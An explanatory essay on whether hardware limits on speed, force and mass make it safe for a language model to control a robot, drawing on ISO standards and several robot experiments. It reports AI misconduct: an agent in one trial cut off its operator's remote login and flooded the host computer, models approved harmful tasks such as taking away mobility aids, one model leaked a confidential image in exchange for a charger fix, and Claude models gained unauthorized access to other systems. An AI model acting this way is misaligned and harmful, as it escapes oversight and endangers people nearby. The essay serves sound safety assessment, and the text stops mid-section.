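# Whether a robot's physical limits justify letting a language model control it

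## The argument from hardware limits

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text and often on images, that generates text in response to input. Since 2022 researchers have connected such models to robots, using the words or code they produce to move arms, wheels and rotors. A language model can therefore physically hurt someone if it misjudges a distance, follows an instruction to do harm, or pursues a goal that nobody gave it.

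The argument from hardware limits is that some robots are so slow, light and weak that they cannot seriously injure anyone, whatever instructions they receive. On this view, people near such a robot need not trust the language model controlling it, so the danger can be lowered without making the model more trustworthy. The argument is appealing partly because a small robot's weight and speed are easy to measure, whereas nobody yet knows how to prove that a language model will behave well.

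### How a language model moves a machine

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Actuation is the power to move something physical, such as a motor, a gripper or a valve. A chain of ordinary software connects the two. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) describes this chain for a ground robot. A person types an instruction, and a nearby server sends it to the model with a description of what the cameras capture. The model returns a plan. The server matches the plan to actions the robot can perform and sends commands over a wireless link to an onboard controller, which carries them out.

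How much the model decides depends on where its output enters this chain. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts robot programs by their distance from the actuator, the part that produces motion. Applying the same idea to injury gives four levels of access.

At the first level, the model writes code that a person can read before running it. How much this protects depends on how carefully the person reads. Once started, the program determines which commands to send, and it can send any that the robot's interface accepts, including full speed. *ModuLoop* (2026) takes a small but riskier step beyond this by having the model both write low-level control code and run it. An agent has direct access once nobody approves each command before it reaches the machine.

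At the second level, the model chooses from a menu of skills prepared by engineers, such as "pick up the cup". SayCan, a 2022 system that Li and colleagues describe, scores each skill against the instruction, weights the score by an estimate of whether the skill can succeed at that moment, and executes the best one. The robot dog in *OpenGo* (2026) works from a similar library, with a separate emergency stop for dangerous states. *OpenGo* also reports that language models are most reliable when they work with skills or plans instead of raw motor commands, but this finding is about completing tasks, not avoiding injury. A menu lets someone check each skill for injury risk, but the model still chooses the order and the object, so a normally harmless "hand over" skill can be dangerous when the gripper holds a knife.

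At the third level the model sends speed or position commands. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Robots*, describe GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, doing this for a robot arm: it looks at images and says where the end of the arm should go, without any training for the particular task. The robot's own controller then works out how hard each motor must turn. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give a standard rule for that step:

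$$u = K(q_{\text{target}} - q) + B(\dot q_{\text{target}} - \dot q) + f$$

Here $u$ is the torque (turning force) at a joint, $q$ is the joint's angle and $\dot q$ its speed. $K$ is a stiffness, $B$ a damping, and $f$ a correction for things like gravity. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a person's hand stops the arm 0.1 radians short of its target, and the stiffness is 200 newton-metres per radian. The controller applies 20 newton-metres, which is a push of 40 newtons half a metre from the joint. If the target is 0.5 radians past the hand, the push grows to 200 newtons, unless the motor or a separate limit stops it first. So a model that sends only target positions also sets the force the arm applies.

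The fourth level is setting the motors' torques directly. Gao and colleagues point out that whatever sends torques takes over more of the work of keeping the machine stable and must meet the controller's deadlines. Language models are badly suited to this. One of the robot controllers in their survey runs a thousand times a second, while one agent that Li and colleagues describe averages 31 model calls and 150 seconds per attempt at a task, or about five seconds a call. In practice, a model working at this level would write a short program to run the fast control loop.

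An agent's actual level of access may differ from what its designers intended. OpenRUA, another system in the survey by Li and colleagues, gives a coding agent a terminal and access to ROS 2, the software through which most research robots expose their sensors and motion commands. In most episodes, the agent writes its own motion control. In a trial run of another system, RHO, an agent cut off the operator's remote login and flooded the host computer with processes until the computer was unusable. If an agent can edit or bypass the software that holds its menu of skills, it has whatever access the underlying system allows, and an assessment has to start from that access.

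### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

Safety engineers use a few terms strictly, as defined in ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety (ISO, 2010). Harm is physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is one in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard, and a hazardous event is one that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

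A closing electric garage door is a hazard even when nobody is near it. A child who stands in the doorway is exposed to that hazard, and a hazardous event occurs if the door starts to close while the child is there. Severity is how bad the resulting harm is, which could be anything from a bruised shoulder to a crushed chest. The probability of harm depends on how often people stand in the doorway, how often the door closes on them, and whether they can get out of the way in time.

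An installer can make a motorized door safer by adding a light beam that reverses the door when something breaks it, or the manufacturer can make the door so light and its motor so weak that it could not crush anyone. ISO calls the second approach inherently safe design. A draft revision of the standard, ISO (2025), ranks it as the first and most important step because properties of the machine itself are likely to go on working, while experience has shown that even well-designed safeguards can fail or be defeated. Someone could tape over the light beam, for example. The draft's examples of inherently safe design include limiting the force, mass or speed of a moving part. The argument from hardware limits applies this old rule of machine design to robots controlled by language models.

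Three physical quantities do most of the work in applying that rule:

- Force is the strength of a push or pull, measured in newtons; holding up a small apple takes about one.
- Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on, which is why a push that is harmless from a palm can break the skin from a screwdriver tip.
- Kinetic energy is the energy of motion, half the mass times the square of the speed, so doubling an arm's speed gives it four times the energy to deliver in a collision.

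The 2010 edition of the standard remains in force. The 2025 draft failed its vote, according to IBF Solutions, and the ballot on a third draft opened in July 2026. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) reproduces the opening clauses of that third draft, which leaves the definitions of harm, hazard and risk unchanged.

### The argument in premises

Stated in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

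1. The machine's worst output has a ceiling: there is a speed, a force and an energy that it cannot exceed.
2. That ceiling holds whatever the model commands.
3. In this place, and for everyone within reach, the ceiling lies below serious injury.
4. So whether the machine seriously injures someone does not depend on the model behaving well.

A serious injury here means grade 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and crash researchers use to grade injuries from 1 to 6. Grade 3 is much more severe than pain or bruising. The conclusion doesn't cover milder injuries, so a robot could still bruise someone if the model controlling it behaves badly.

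A little notation shows why the model drops out. Let $C$ be the set of all sequences of commands that the agent could send, and let $w$ be the place, with its people and objects. Write $h(c, w)$ for the grade of the worst injury that the sequence $c$ could cause there. The machine's capacity for harm in that place is

$$H(w) = \max_{c \in C} h(c, w)$$

The three premises together amount to the claim that $H(w)$ is below 3. A good model and a malicious one differ in how likely they are to send each sequence, but if no sequence in $C$ can cause a grade 3 injury, that difference doesn't affect whether such an injury happens. Capacity for harm can be assessed without a probability, whereas ISO's definition of risk requires one, and nobody has a good estimate of it for a language model.

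This also makes the argument more demanding than an ordinary risk assessment. Under ISO 12100, designers should consider a machine's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the standard defines by "readily predictable human behaviour". A language model's commands are not human behaviour and are often unpredictable. The 2025 draft adds the unintended "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence to its list of reasons why a machine may malfunction, but this probably does not cover a model that has not changed since its release and issues a terrible command. Nagaraja and colleagues take the stricter approach that the argument requires, treating the model as an untrusted advisor and never assuming that its output is safe.

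Each premise can fail separately, so each needs its own test. Testing premise 1, the ceiling on output, means measuring how fast the machine moves, how much of its mass moves, how hard it pushes, and what payload it can carry. Payload, which is anything the machine carries or holds, is the easiest to overlook because the agent may pick it up itself. Some machines come with part of this work done. The trade notice *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, introduced new robot classes. Class I covers robots whose moving mass, top speed and force all stay below low limits by design.

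Judging safety requires comparing measurements with what a human body can withstand. This comparison tests premise 3. It involves finding the injury limits for different kinds of contact, then adjusting them for the people and surroundings present. A push that would not hurt an adult on level ground could cause a dangerous fall at the top of a staircase.

Testing premise 2 means checking that the ceiling holds under any command, including long sequences of commands as well as single bad ones. Li and colleagues cite a warning from work on a system called FAEA that persistent retrying can be hazardous near people, and they conclude that robot-side limits need assessing under the commands and retries that the agent actually produces. Even that standard is too lenient for this argument, because the agent may later issue commands that it never issued in testing. The type of limit also matters,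 because a motor cannot exceed its physical top speed whatever the command, but a speed limit in a settings file holds only until the file is changed, possibly by the agent.

### A limit in the machine and a limit in the model

A different argument, that today's language models are not capable enough with robots to do serious harm, reaches a similar conclusion and is easy to confuse with this one. The claim may be true of a particular model at a particular time, but it goes out of date.

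In *Project Pilot*, Anthropic and Andon Labs split the job of finding and following a person with an indoor drone into five sub-tasks and tested 15 models on them in simulation. Newer models got further on every sub-task. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat a baseline built by people working with coding agents on every sub-task except turning video into a 3D map of the office. When it flew a real drone, mistakes in its map led it to fly into a wall that it took for a doorway. Anyone who had relied on the models' incompetence would now be relying on that one weakness in mapping. The experiment covered only slow drones in one office, but the improvement in newer models is hard to dispute. Changing only the model can also make a large difference. Li and colleagues report that, on one pair of simulated tests, OpenRUA succeeded 24.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5 and 72.5% with Claude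 Opus 5.

Another weakness in the argument from incompetence is that a model can hit someone without having the skill to follow a chosen person. When a clumsy model controls a heavy machine, its clumsiness is what makes it dangerous.

A robot's physical limits can also stop holding if someone fits a stronger motor or a longer tool, or moves the robot from a laboratory to a nursery. But these are changes to the robot or its surroundings, and whoever is responsible for the robot can require a new assessment before each one. A model can improve when the company that runs it updates it, without anyone near the robot changing anything.

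Better models can weaken the hardware argument in one way. The true value of $H(w)$ does not change when the model improves, because it already covers every possible sequence of commands. But people only have an estimate of $H(w)$, which they make by trying to think of the worst thing the machine could do. A more capable model may find something they missed, such as a use for a nearby object or a way to wedge a door. The estimate is most reliable for machines so simple that there is little to miss.

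### From "no serious injury" to "justified"

Even if all three premises hold, it does not follow that giving the model access is justified. The conclusion allows any number of minor injuries. It also concerns only people, and ISO 12100 likewise leaves out damage to property, domestic animals and the environment, so the risk of a weak arm knocking a candle into a curtain will be counted only if someone assesses the robot's surroundings. A drone that follows someone around an office can wrong them without touching them. The argument also covers only one machine at a time, but an agent with a terminal may be able to reach others on the same network.

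The argument from hardware limits leaves out tolerable risk, which ISO's 2025 draft defines as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values and at least meeting the law. Force and speed measurements help people judge what is tolerable, but they aren't enough to settle it. A robotics laboratory and a primary school could reasonably reach different judgements about the same robot arm.

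## What language models have done with robots

The argument from hardware limits has to hold against the worst commands that a model could send. Since 2025 several groups have published experiments that favour this strict approach over the less demanding one of finding out what models actually do with robots and preparing for that. Anyone assessing a robot should therefore assume that the model may send any command that the robot's interface permits.

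There is plenty of evidence that dangerous commands can result from mistakes by models and the people instructing them, and some of it comes from real robots moving near people. There is also plenty of evidence that models comply with harmful requests, but most of it comes from text and simulation. There is little evidence of models using robots for aims of their own.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

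In August 2025 Anthropic randomly split eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams, one with access to its language model Claude and one without. Each team had a four-legged robot dog and one day to make it fetch a beach ball. They started with the manufacturer's controller, then used their own software, and finally tried to make the dog fetch the ball with nobody steering. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six, and the team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks both completed. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball by itself.

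The team using Claude told its robot dog to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, while the other team was sitting around a table less than five metres away. The dog headed straight for them, and the event's organizer grabbed it and switched it off before it did any damage. Claude had written most of the control program, but the error was in the team's own arithmetic.

The danger in that command came from the position of the table. One metre per second is a slow walk, so a filter that rejected unusual speeds would probably have let the command through. A person close enough to catch the dog stopped it, but that would not have worked with a much heavier robot.

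The participants also unlocked the dogs' built-in routines. Over the day the robots danced, stood on their hind legs and did backflips, and the backflips startled many of the people in the room. Fetching a ball requires none of these movements, so an assessor who had listed only what the task called for would have considered walking and turning but missed the backflips.

One example is enough to show that an ordinary command can send a robot at people, and that a robot may be able to do more than its users expect. The study covered two teams on one day, far too few to estimate how often this happens, and Anthropic lists the small sample among its limitations.

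Before that experiment, Anthropic had checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone, but the model got stuck connecting to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes the second phase, in which Anthropic used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. The model did the rest, in three trials. The table compares it with the two human teams.

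| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Those four and one more | not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The model did not have direct access to the robot, because a researcher approved its commands. It is less clear how much the approval protected anyone. If the model wrote all of its code during the five timed tasks, a person would have had to read about 86 lines a minute to keep up, and Ilie and colleagues don't say how closely the researcher read. People who let a model write the code may also know less about what it does. There was a hint of this in the first phase, when participants on both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz about the robot's software.

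Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It could move the dog behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but with poor control. After some practice, people using the hand controller had fetched the ball by watching where it went and correcting the next push. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the task was possible for this robot.

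The model can take control of an unfamiliar robot in minutes but is much worse at adjusting the robot's movements to what is happening in front of it, which is an awkward combination for safety. Ilie and colleagues add that the improvement came from general progress in the models, not from a concerted effort to make the model better at robotics. An update that the developer advertises as better at programming may therefore also change what the model can do with a robot, and people near the robot can't expect a warning.

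### A menu of simple actions and a flight of stairs

One response to the runaway dog would be to give the model a short list of actions to choose from instead of letting it write its own control programs. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested models with roughly this arrangement. The robot was a TurtleBot 4, which has wheels, a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. The model chose one action at a time, such as driving a set distance, turning by an angle, going to a point on a map, taking a photograph or sending a message. The robot's own software planned routes and avoided obstacles.

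The researchers built six tasks around the request to "pass the butter" and ran each one five times per model. The robot had to find some packages, work out which one held the butter, and deliver it to someone who might have left their desk. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, using the same tools and without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance, and averaged 95%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, at 7%.

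All of these models date from October 2025 or earlier, so 40% is probably a poor guide to what a current model would score. Opus 4.1, working alone, got stuck connecting to the robot dog, while Opus 4.7, also alone, finished five tasks in about 12 minutes. The kinds of failure are more useful to an assessor than the totals. No model detected that the person it was delivering to had moved. When a task required waiting until someone had taken the butter, the models mostly didn't wait. In one run, Grok 4 sent the robot back to its dock six seconds after announcing the delivery. This hardly matters when the robot is carrying butter on a tray, but a robot that drives off while someone is leaning on it or reaching across it could hurt them.

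The scores don't include the most serious failures, which happened by accident during testing. At first, a model would try to drive the robot down stairs because nobody had told it that the robot had wheels. Once Sharrock and colleagues added this to its instructions, it began to avoid stairs, but it often failed to tell them from ramps and other surfaces. It also drove the robot off the edge of some stairs while moving closer to take a photograph to warn the researchers about them.

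Every action on this menu is mild on a flat floor, but at the top of a staircase the same actions can drop the robot on whoever is below, with energy from the height rather than the motors. Better knowledge would not have been enough to prevent the last fall, since the model had already identified the stairs as a danger but misjudged a short movement. Sharrock and colleagues also point out that nobody could write down every physical constraint that might matter for a more complex robot. In any case, an instruction to avoid stairs is a limit in the model, and it works only as long as the model follows it correctly.

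### Drones that follow people

The drone experiment in *Project Pilot* used more capable models and a machine that can reach people more easily. In its benchmark, Drone-Bench, the model writes programs to fly the drone instead of steering it directly. In the forum thread *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding*, a reply that appears to come from the developers explains that when a model picked every movement itself, the drone was too slow to follow anyone, and models were "really bad at this".

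Once a language model has written a program for a robot, the robot's speed depends on that program and the hardware, so the model's slow responses cannot be relied on to keep the robot slow.

The results also depend on whether one counts the best runs or the average. Anthropic reports that, with ten simulated runs, models reached the baseline at least once on four of the five sub-tasks. On the fifth, building a 3D map from video, the best result was about 47% of the baseline. On average, even the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, reached the baseline on only three sub-tasks. The best runs were about six months ahead of the average ones. On the real drone, Fable 5 followed the person more closely than the baseline program did, but its faulty map also sent the drone into a wall.

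The best run matters most for judging the risk of misuse, because someone who wants a drone to follow a person can keep trying until a program works. The risk of accidents is better judged by the worst run, but benchmarks rarely report what happened in it. A score based on completing tasks may count a drone that hovered harmlessly the same as one that flew into someone's face.

Models sometimes steer drones directly. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* reports that small, freely available models navigated well when placed in a drone's control loop, a more encouraging result than the Drone-Bench developers had. They had trouble following the required command format and ending the task properly. A drone that reaches the right place and then keeps going may do more damage than one that never gets there, and an assessment that covers only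 the intended flight would miss this risk.

### Instructions to do harm

The instructions in these experiments were harmless, but other researchers have studied how models respond to harmful ones. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested several models without moving a robot. They gave the models a written description of a robot with arms, a vision system and the ability to talk to people, then asked them to rate a list of tasks, 31 of them harmful. In one version of the test, the models rated how feasible each task was, and in another they also rated whether it was acceptable.

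The pass mark was very strict, because a model failed if it rated even one harmful task as acceptable or feasible. It also failed if it rated as feasible an impossible task, such as sorting people into criminals and non-criminals by their appearance. Every model failed, according to *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), a summary of the work by King's College London, one of the universities involved. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from the person using it. Several also rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife, or to photograph people in the shower without their consent.

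The finding that every model failed is less damning than it sounds, because rating a theft as feasible is different from agreeing to commit it, and a model failed whether it gave one bad rating or 31. Newer models may also do better, since the paper first appeared in June 2024. The strict pass mark still suits someone who needs to know whether a harmful command could ever get through, but it doesn't measure how often one would.

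The mobility aid is a particularly good test of the argument from hardware limits, because a robot needs very little strength to take away a crutch. If the owner then falls, the injury comes from hitting the floor, so a limit on the robot's force would not have prevented it.

Azeem and colleagues also found that a model's instructions to a robot could depend on the description of the person in front of it. When they asked models to predict how close different people would want a robot to come, GPT-3.5 chose "far" only for an autistic person, while Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on a local computer, chose it for atheist and Jewish people. Both models are now old, but the finding makes it harder to generalize from tests, because a robot that behaves well around a laboratory's staff may behave differently around other people.

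A more recent test came closer to actual robot control. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models each control a simulated robot in a hospital room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. The robot had 11 skills, such as going to a place or picking up an object. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories. Some involved open violence, such as pushing a patient out of bed, while others involved ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication.

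The test used a simulated robot. Each model replied with a command or a refusal, and a mock server answered the commands as though the robot had carried them out. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then judged whether the response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The two researchers checked 45 of these judgements and found them broadly consistent with their own.

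On average, the models broke a principle in response to 54.4% of the 270 instructions. The best model did so for 17 of them (6.3%) and the worst for 265 (98.1%). The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models, which companies keep on their own servers, and 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Claude models averaged 13.5% and Llama models 80.7%.

These rates measure how readily a model goes along with an instruction, not how often someone gets hurt. Showing a patient's records on a television also counted as a violation, and a real robot might be too weak to push anyone out of bed. Nakao and Takemoto switched off extended reasoning in almost all the models, so rates in practice could differ. They suggest the real risk could be higher, because earlier work found that models refuse less reliably when they must answer in structured commands, as robot software usually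 requires.

Newer models had lower rates, and larger open-weight models did better than smaller ones. But a robot's owner can't always choose the safest model. Nakao and Takemoto note that privacy rules may stop a hospital from sending patient data to an outside company, which leaves it with an open-weight model that it runs itself. Adding a reminder to act responsibly did little for the models with the highest rates, lowering the average among 17 of them from 90.1% to 84.6%.

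Even the best model, with a violation rate of 6.3%, offers little protection against someone who keeps asking. A person who drew 11 instructions at random from the list would have about an even chance of getting at least one violation. People who mean harm can also choose their wording, and researchers have already found ways to bypass the refusals of models that control robots.

Models refused more reliably when told to do something obviously destructive, such as break equipment or steal supplies. They refused less reliably when told to delay an emergency response or change a medical device's settings, which can look like ordinary clinical work. The command for the robot dog to walk for five seconds was likewise dangerous only because of the circumstances.

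Ignoring an alarm also requires no force or speed. If a ward relies on a robot to respond to the alarm, doing nothing is one of the most dangerous things the robot can do. An assessor therefore has to consider what happens when the model sends no command, at least where people depend on the robot to act.

### Aims of the model's own

A model could also send a dangerous command because it is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Many AI safety researchers worry about this possibility most, and robot experiments offer the least evidence for it.

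*Butter-Bench* comes closest to a test. Sharrock and colleagues let the robot's battery run low and led the model to believe that the charger was broken. They then offered to fix the charger if the model did something it should not, such as sending a picture of a confidential document on a laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture. GPT-5 refused to share the text on the screen but gave the exact location of the open laptop.

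This is weak evidence of self-preservation. Sharrock and colleagues say Claude may not have understood that the document was confidential, in which case its response was an error. The low battery mattered only if a model reveals more when the battery is low than when it is full, and the exchanges they print don't allow that comparison.

The idea for the test came from an accident while the researchers were developing the setup, when a robot running Claude Sonnet 3.5 was low on power and its charging dock failed. As the robot kept failing to dock, the model produced pages of increasingly strange text, including a statement that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos". The researchers could not reproduce this with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis as its attempts to charge failed.

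Dramatic text is weak evidence that a language model has an aim, because a model can imitate a rebellious computer from fiction without having one. Sharrock and colleagues also don't report that the robot did anything dangerous at the time. But the episode does show that an ordinary problem, such as a faulty charger, can make a model's output drift far from anything people would have listed as likely.

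Outside robotics, Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. Such incidents make it harder to dismiss the possibility that a model will exceed its permissions when it controls a machine, but they don't establish a motive. The motive is also unclear in the RHO trial, where the agent that cut off its operator's remote login could have been clumsily trying to get on with its task.

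An assessor who relies on hardware limits doesn't need to determine what the model was trying to do. The cause of a failure matters more for other safeguards. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop it from misjudging the distance to a staircase. A better map may help with that, but the model could still obey a stalker.

### How much a clean test record can prove

Engineers normally estimate how likely a failure is rather than assume that everything that could go wrong will. Experiments of this size can't support a useful estimate for rare events, even if most models send sensible commands most of the time.

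Suppose that a model sends a dangerous command in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no dangerous command in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This comes to about 45% for five runs, the number that Sharrock and colleagues gave each model on each task, and about 26% for ten. For example, a model that sends a dangerous command in a quarter of its runs would still have about a one in 18 chance of sending none in ten runs. Getting the figure down to one run in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean runs.

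Those runs would also have to resemble real use, but they would cover only one version of the model and only the places and requests the testers thought of. A new version would need new tests, since the robot dog experiments show how much can change in under a year. People who want to cause harm will look for the requests the testers left out.

Testing is still worth doing because it can uncover dangers that nobody expected, as it did with the stairs, but it can't show that the model will never send a particular command that the interface permits. So the assessor has to consider full speed in any direction, the same command repeated hundreds of times, a stop in the wrong place, a failure to stop, and every built-in routine that the interface can trigger. The assessor doesn't have to consider commands that the interface doesn't allow or movements that the hardware can't make, such as a backflip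 by a wheeled robot.

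## Measuring speed, moving mass, force and payload

An assessor who assumes a machine will receive the worst commands its interface permits needs to know how it responds to them. One example is a small robot arm clamped to a desk. It has 8 kg of moving parts, including a built-in gripper, and carries a 1 kg payload.

### Unlocking the machine

The measurements should cover every mode, setting and built-in routine available on the robot, because the agent may use any of them. ISO's 2025 standard for industrial robots already takes this approach for Class I. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains that a robot qualifies based on the most its arm can do with no safety function limiting it. The limits are 10 kg of moving mass, 250 mm/s at the tool and 50 N of force.

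Speed measured under default settings can be misleading, as it is for the Create 3, a small wheeled base for students and developers. Its safety features normally limit it to 0.306 m/s. According to iRobot's *Create® 3 Safety Overrides*, changing one parameter lets it reach its "true maximum speed" of 0.460 m/s, at which it has 2.3 times the kinetic energy. The software temporarily restores the safety features whenever the base runs a built-in behaviour, so a test run during one would probably record the lower speed. Defaults also differ between products that use the same base. Trossen Robotics' *Create® 3 Setup* lists a default configuration with all safety features off.

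Adjustable limits are common on other machines. Bear Robotics' *Settings* lists a top speed that software can set from 0.2 to 1.2 m/s, with a default of 0.8 m/s. Standard Bots' robot arms come with factory safety limits that the user can switch off and edit.

A workable procedure, with nobody within reach of the machine, is:

1. List every mode, setting and built-in routine that the interface exposes, whether or not the job needs it.
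2. Switch off every limit that software sets, or raise it as far as it will go.
3. Run each routine, then drive each joint or wheel at full command, first alone and then together with the others.
4. Repeat with the heaviest payload that the machine can lift.
5. Cut the power in the middle of a movement and see what drops, swings or lets go.

If a limit looks hard for the agent to remove, the limited figure is also worth recording, along with what enforces the limit. The unlocked figure is the one to use until someone has checked that the limit holds.

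### Speed at the fastest point

On a turning arm, the points farthest from the joint move fastest. If the joint turns at $\omega$ radians per second, a point at distance $r$ from it moves at

$$v = \omega r$$

An arm with a 1 m reach turning at 90 degrees (1.57 radians) a second has a tip speed of 1.57 m/s.

Several joints can turn at once, and their contributions can add up. A safe upper bound for the tip is

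$$v_{\max} \le \sum_i \omega_i r_i$$

where $\omega_i$ is the top speed of joint $i$ and $r_i$ is the farthest that the tip can get from it. The real maximum is usually lower, because the joints rarely all move the tip in the same direction. If the arm rides on a wheeled base, the speed of the base comes on top.

Universal Robots' data sheet *UR10e* describes an industrial arm with a reach of 1.3 m and a base joint that turns at up to 120 degrees a second. That joint alone could move the tip at about 2.7 m/s. A tool that sticks out another 30 cm would add about 0.6 m/s at its far end, so the measurement has to include whatever the arm is holding.

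A robot's fastest point may be the tip of a propeller rather than part of an arm. If a drone flies at walking pace on 6 cm blades that turn 15,000 times a minute, its blade tips move at about 94 m/s.

Speed also affects how far a machine travels after it receives a stop signal. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* tells assessors to account for this movement. An arm that slows evenly from 1 m/s to rest in 0.3 seconds travels another 15 cm, so it can reach a hand that was clear of it when the stop began.

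### Moving mass and energy

The energy of a moving mass $m$ at speed $v$ is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2$$

so doubling the mass doubles the energy, and doubling the speed quadruples it.

The relevant mass is that of the moving parts, not the shipping weight. For Class I, Ferraro and colleagues explain, the manufacturer leaves out a fixed base but includes the base and its fastenings if the base will move in use. They therefore expect most mobile robots to fall outside Class I. Similarly, the desk arm's 8 kg figure would no longer apply if the arm were moved onto a cart.

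Not all of the moving mass takes part in a collision either, because the parts near the base barely move while the tip swings. The share that does take part is the effective mass. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, has a simple rule for estimating it, which Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, set out as

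$$m_R = \frac{M}{2} + m_L$$

where $M$ is the total mass of the moving parts and $m_L$ is the payload. For the desk arm this gives 8/2 + 1 = 5 kg. At a tip speed of 1 m/s its energy is 2.5 J. At 0.25 m/s, the Class I speed limit, it is 0.16 J, a sixteenth as much. How badly either blow would hurt depends on where it lands and over what area.

The rule is rough, and *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) warns that assumptions in the specification may affect safety assessments. Effective mass is a good example. Svarny and colleagues drove two arms, the UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a force gauge 934 times at 0.2 to 0.4 m/s. At the same speed, the force could more than double from one part of the workspace to another. It was generally highest near the base and at low heights.

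The rule can't reproduce this, because it assigns an arm the same effective mass everywhere. If the arm hits a body part that cannot move away, the simple model behind the specification predicts a peak force of

$$F = v\sqrt{k\,m_R}$$

where $k$ is the stiffness of the body part. The UR10e has about 30 kg of moving parts, so with no payload its effective mass is 15 kg. For the back of a hand, with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, the model predicts about 320 N at 0.3 m/s. The formula that Svarny and colleagues fitted to their readings, applied 14 cm above the base, gives about 450 N at 61 cm from the base and about 270 N at 89 cm. The rule is therefore too optimistic in one place and too cautious in another, on the same arm doing the same thing.

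A more exact formula makes the effective mass depend on the arm's posture and on the direction of the blow:

$$\frac{1}{m_u} = u^{T} J A^{-1} J^{T} u$$

Here $u$ is the direction, $A$ is a matrix describing how the arm's mass resists motion at each joint, and $J$ is a matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the point that hits. Few assessors can use this formula for a commercial robot. Svarny and colleagues note that accurate mass data for these arms are unavailable and the manufacturers keep their controllers closed. They also leave open whether effective mass fully explains their results, since the controllers probably react fast enough to change the force during the impact.

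A simpler case shows why measuring only the tip is a mistake. For a uniform rod that pivots at one end, the effective mass is a third of the rod's mass at the tip and four thirds of it at the halfway point. The halfway point moves at half the speed of the tip, so the kinetic energy is the same at both points. A robot's elbow can therefore hit about as hard as its faster-moving gripper.

Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) estimate the collision force separately for different parts of a robot, using the effective mass and speed of each link. Their aim is to let a robot keep working when a contact would stay within the limits, but an assessor could use the same calculation to look for the part with the highest force. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, says some installations need to monitor individual joints as well as the tool.

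### Force near the joint

A collision needs speed, but a squeeze does not. A joint that applies a torque $\tau$ pushes at distance $r$ with a force of

$$F = \frac{\tau}{r}$$

A joint with 10 N·m of torque pushes with 50 N at 20 cm from its axis and 200 N at 5 cm. The strongest squeeze may therefore be in the fold of an elbow, where a finger can get between two links. A force gauge under the gripper would not measure it.

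Data sheets often leave out joint torque, but the rated payload gives a minimum. To hold its rated 12.5 kg at its full reach of 1.3 m, the UR10e needs about 160 N·m at the shoulder joint, plus whatever it takes to support the arm's own weight. At 20 cm from the joint, 160 N·m produces a force of about 800 N. The 100 N force range on the Universal Robots data sheet is the range of the force sensor at the tool, not the most that the arm can push.

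A force limit in the settings doesn't necessarily cap the force of a collision, because the moving mass still has to stop. Svarny and colleagues set the UR10e's tool force limit to 120 N, and some impacts still exceeded 500 N. Cutting the KUKA arm's torque limit from 30 to 10 N·m lowered its impact forces by only about 5% on average. The assessor needs to test steady pushes and impacts separately.

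The force also depends on direction, because when an arm presses down, its own weight adds to the push from the motors. The Class I test that Ferraro and colleagues describe measures the clamping force both downwards and sideways.

Tyre grip usually limits how hard a wheeled robot can push steadily. Grip increases with weight, so a robot carrying a heavy load may push harder as well as hit harder.

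### Payload

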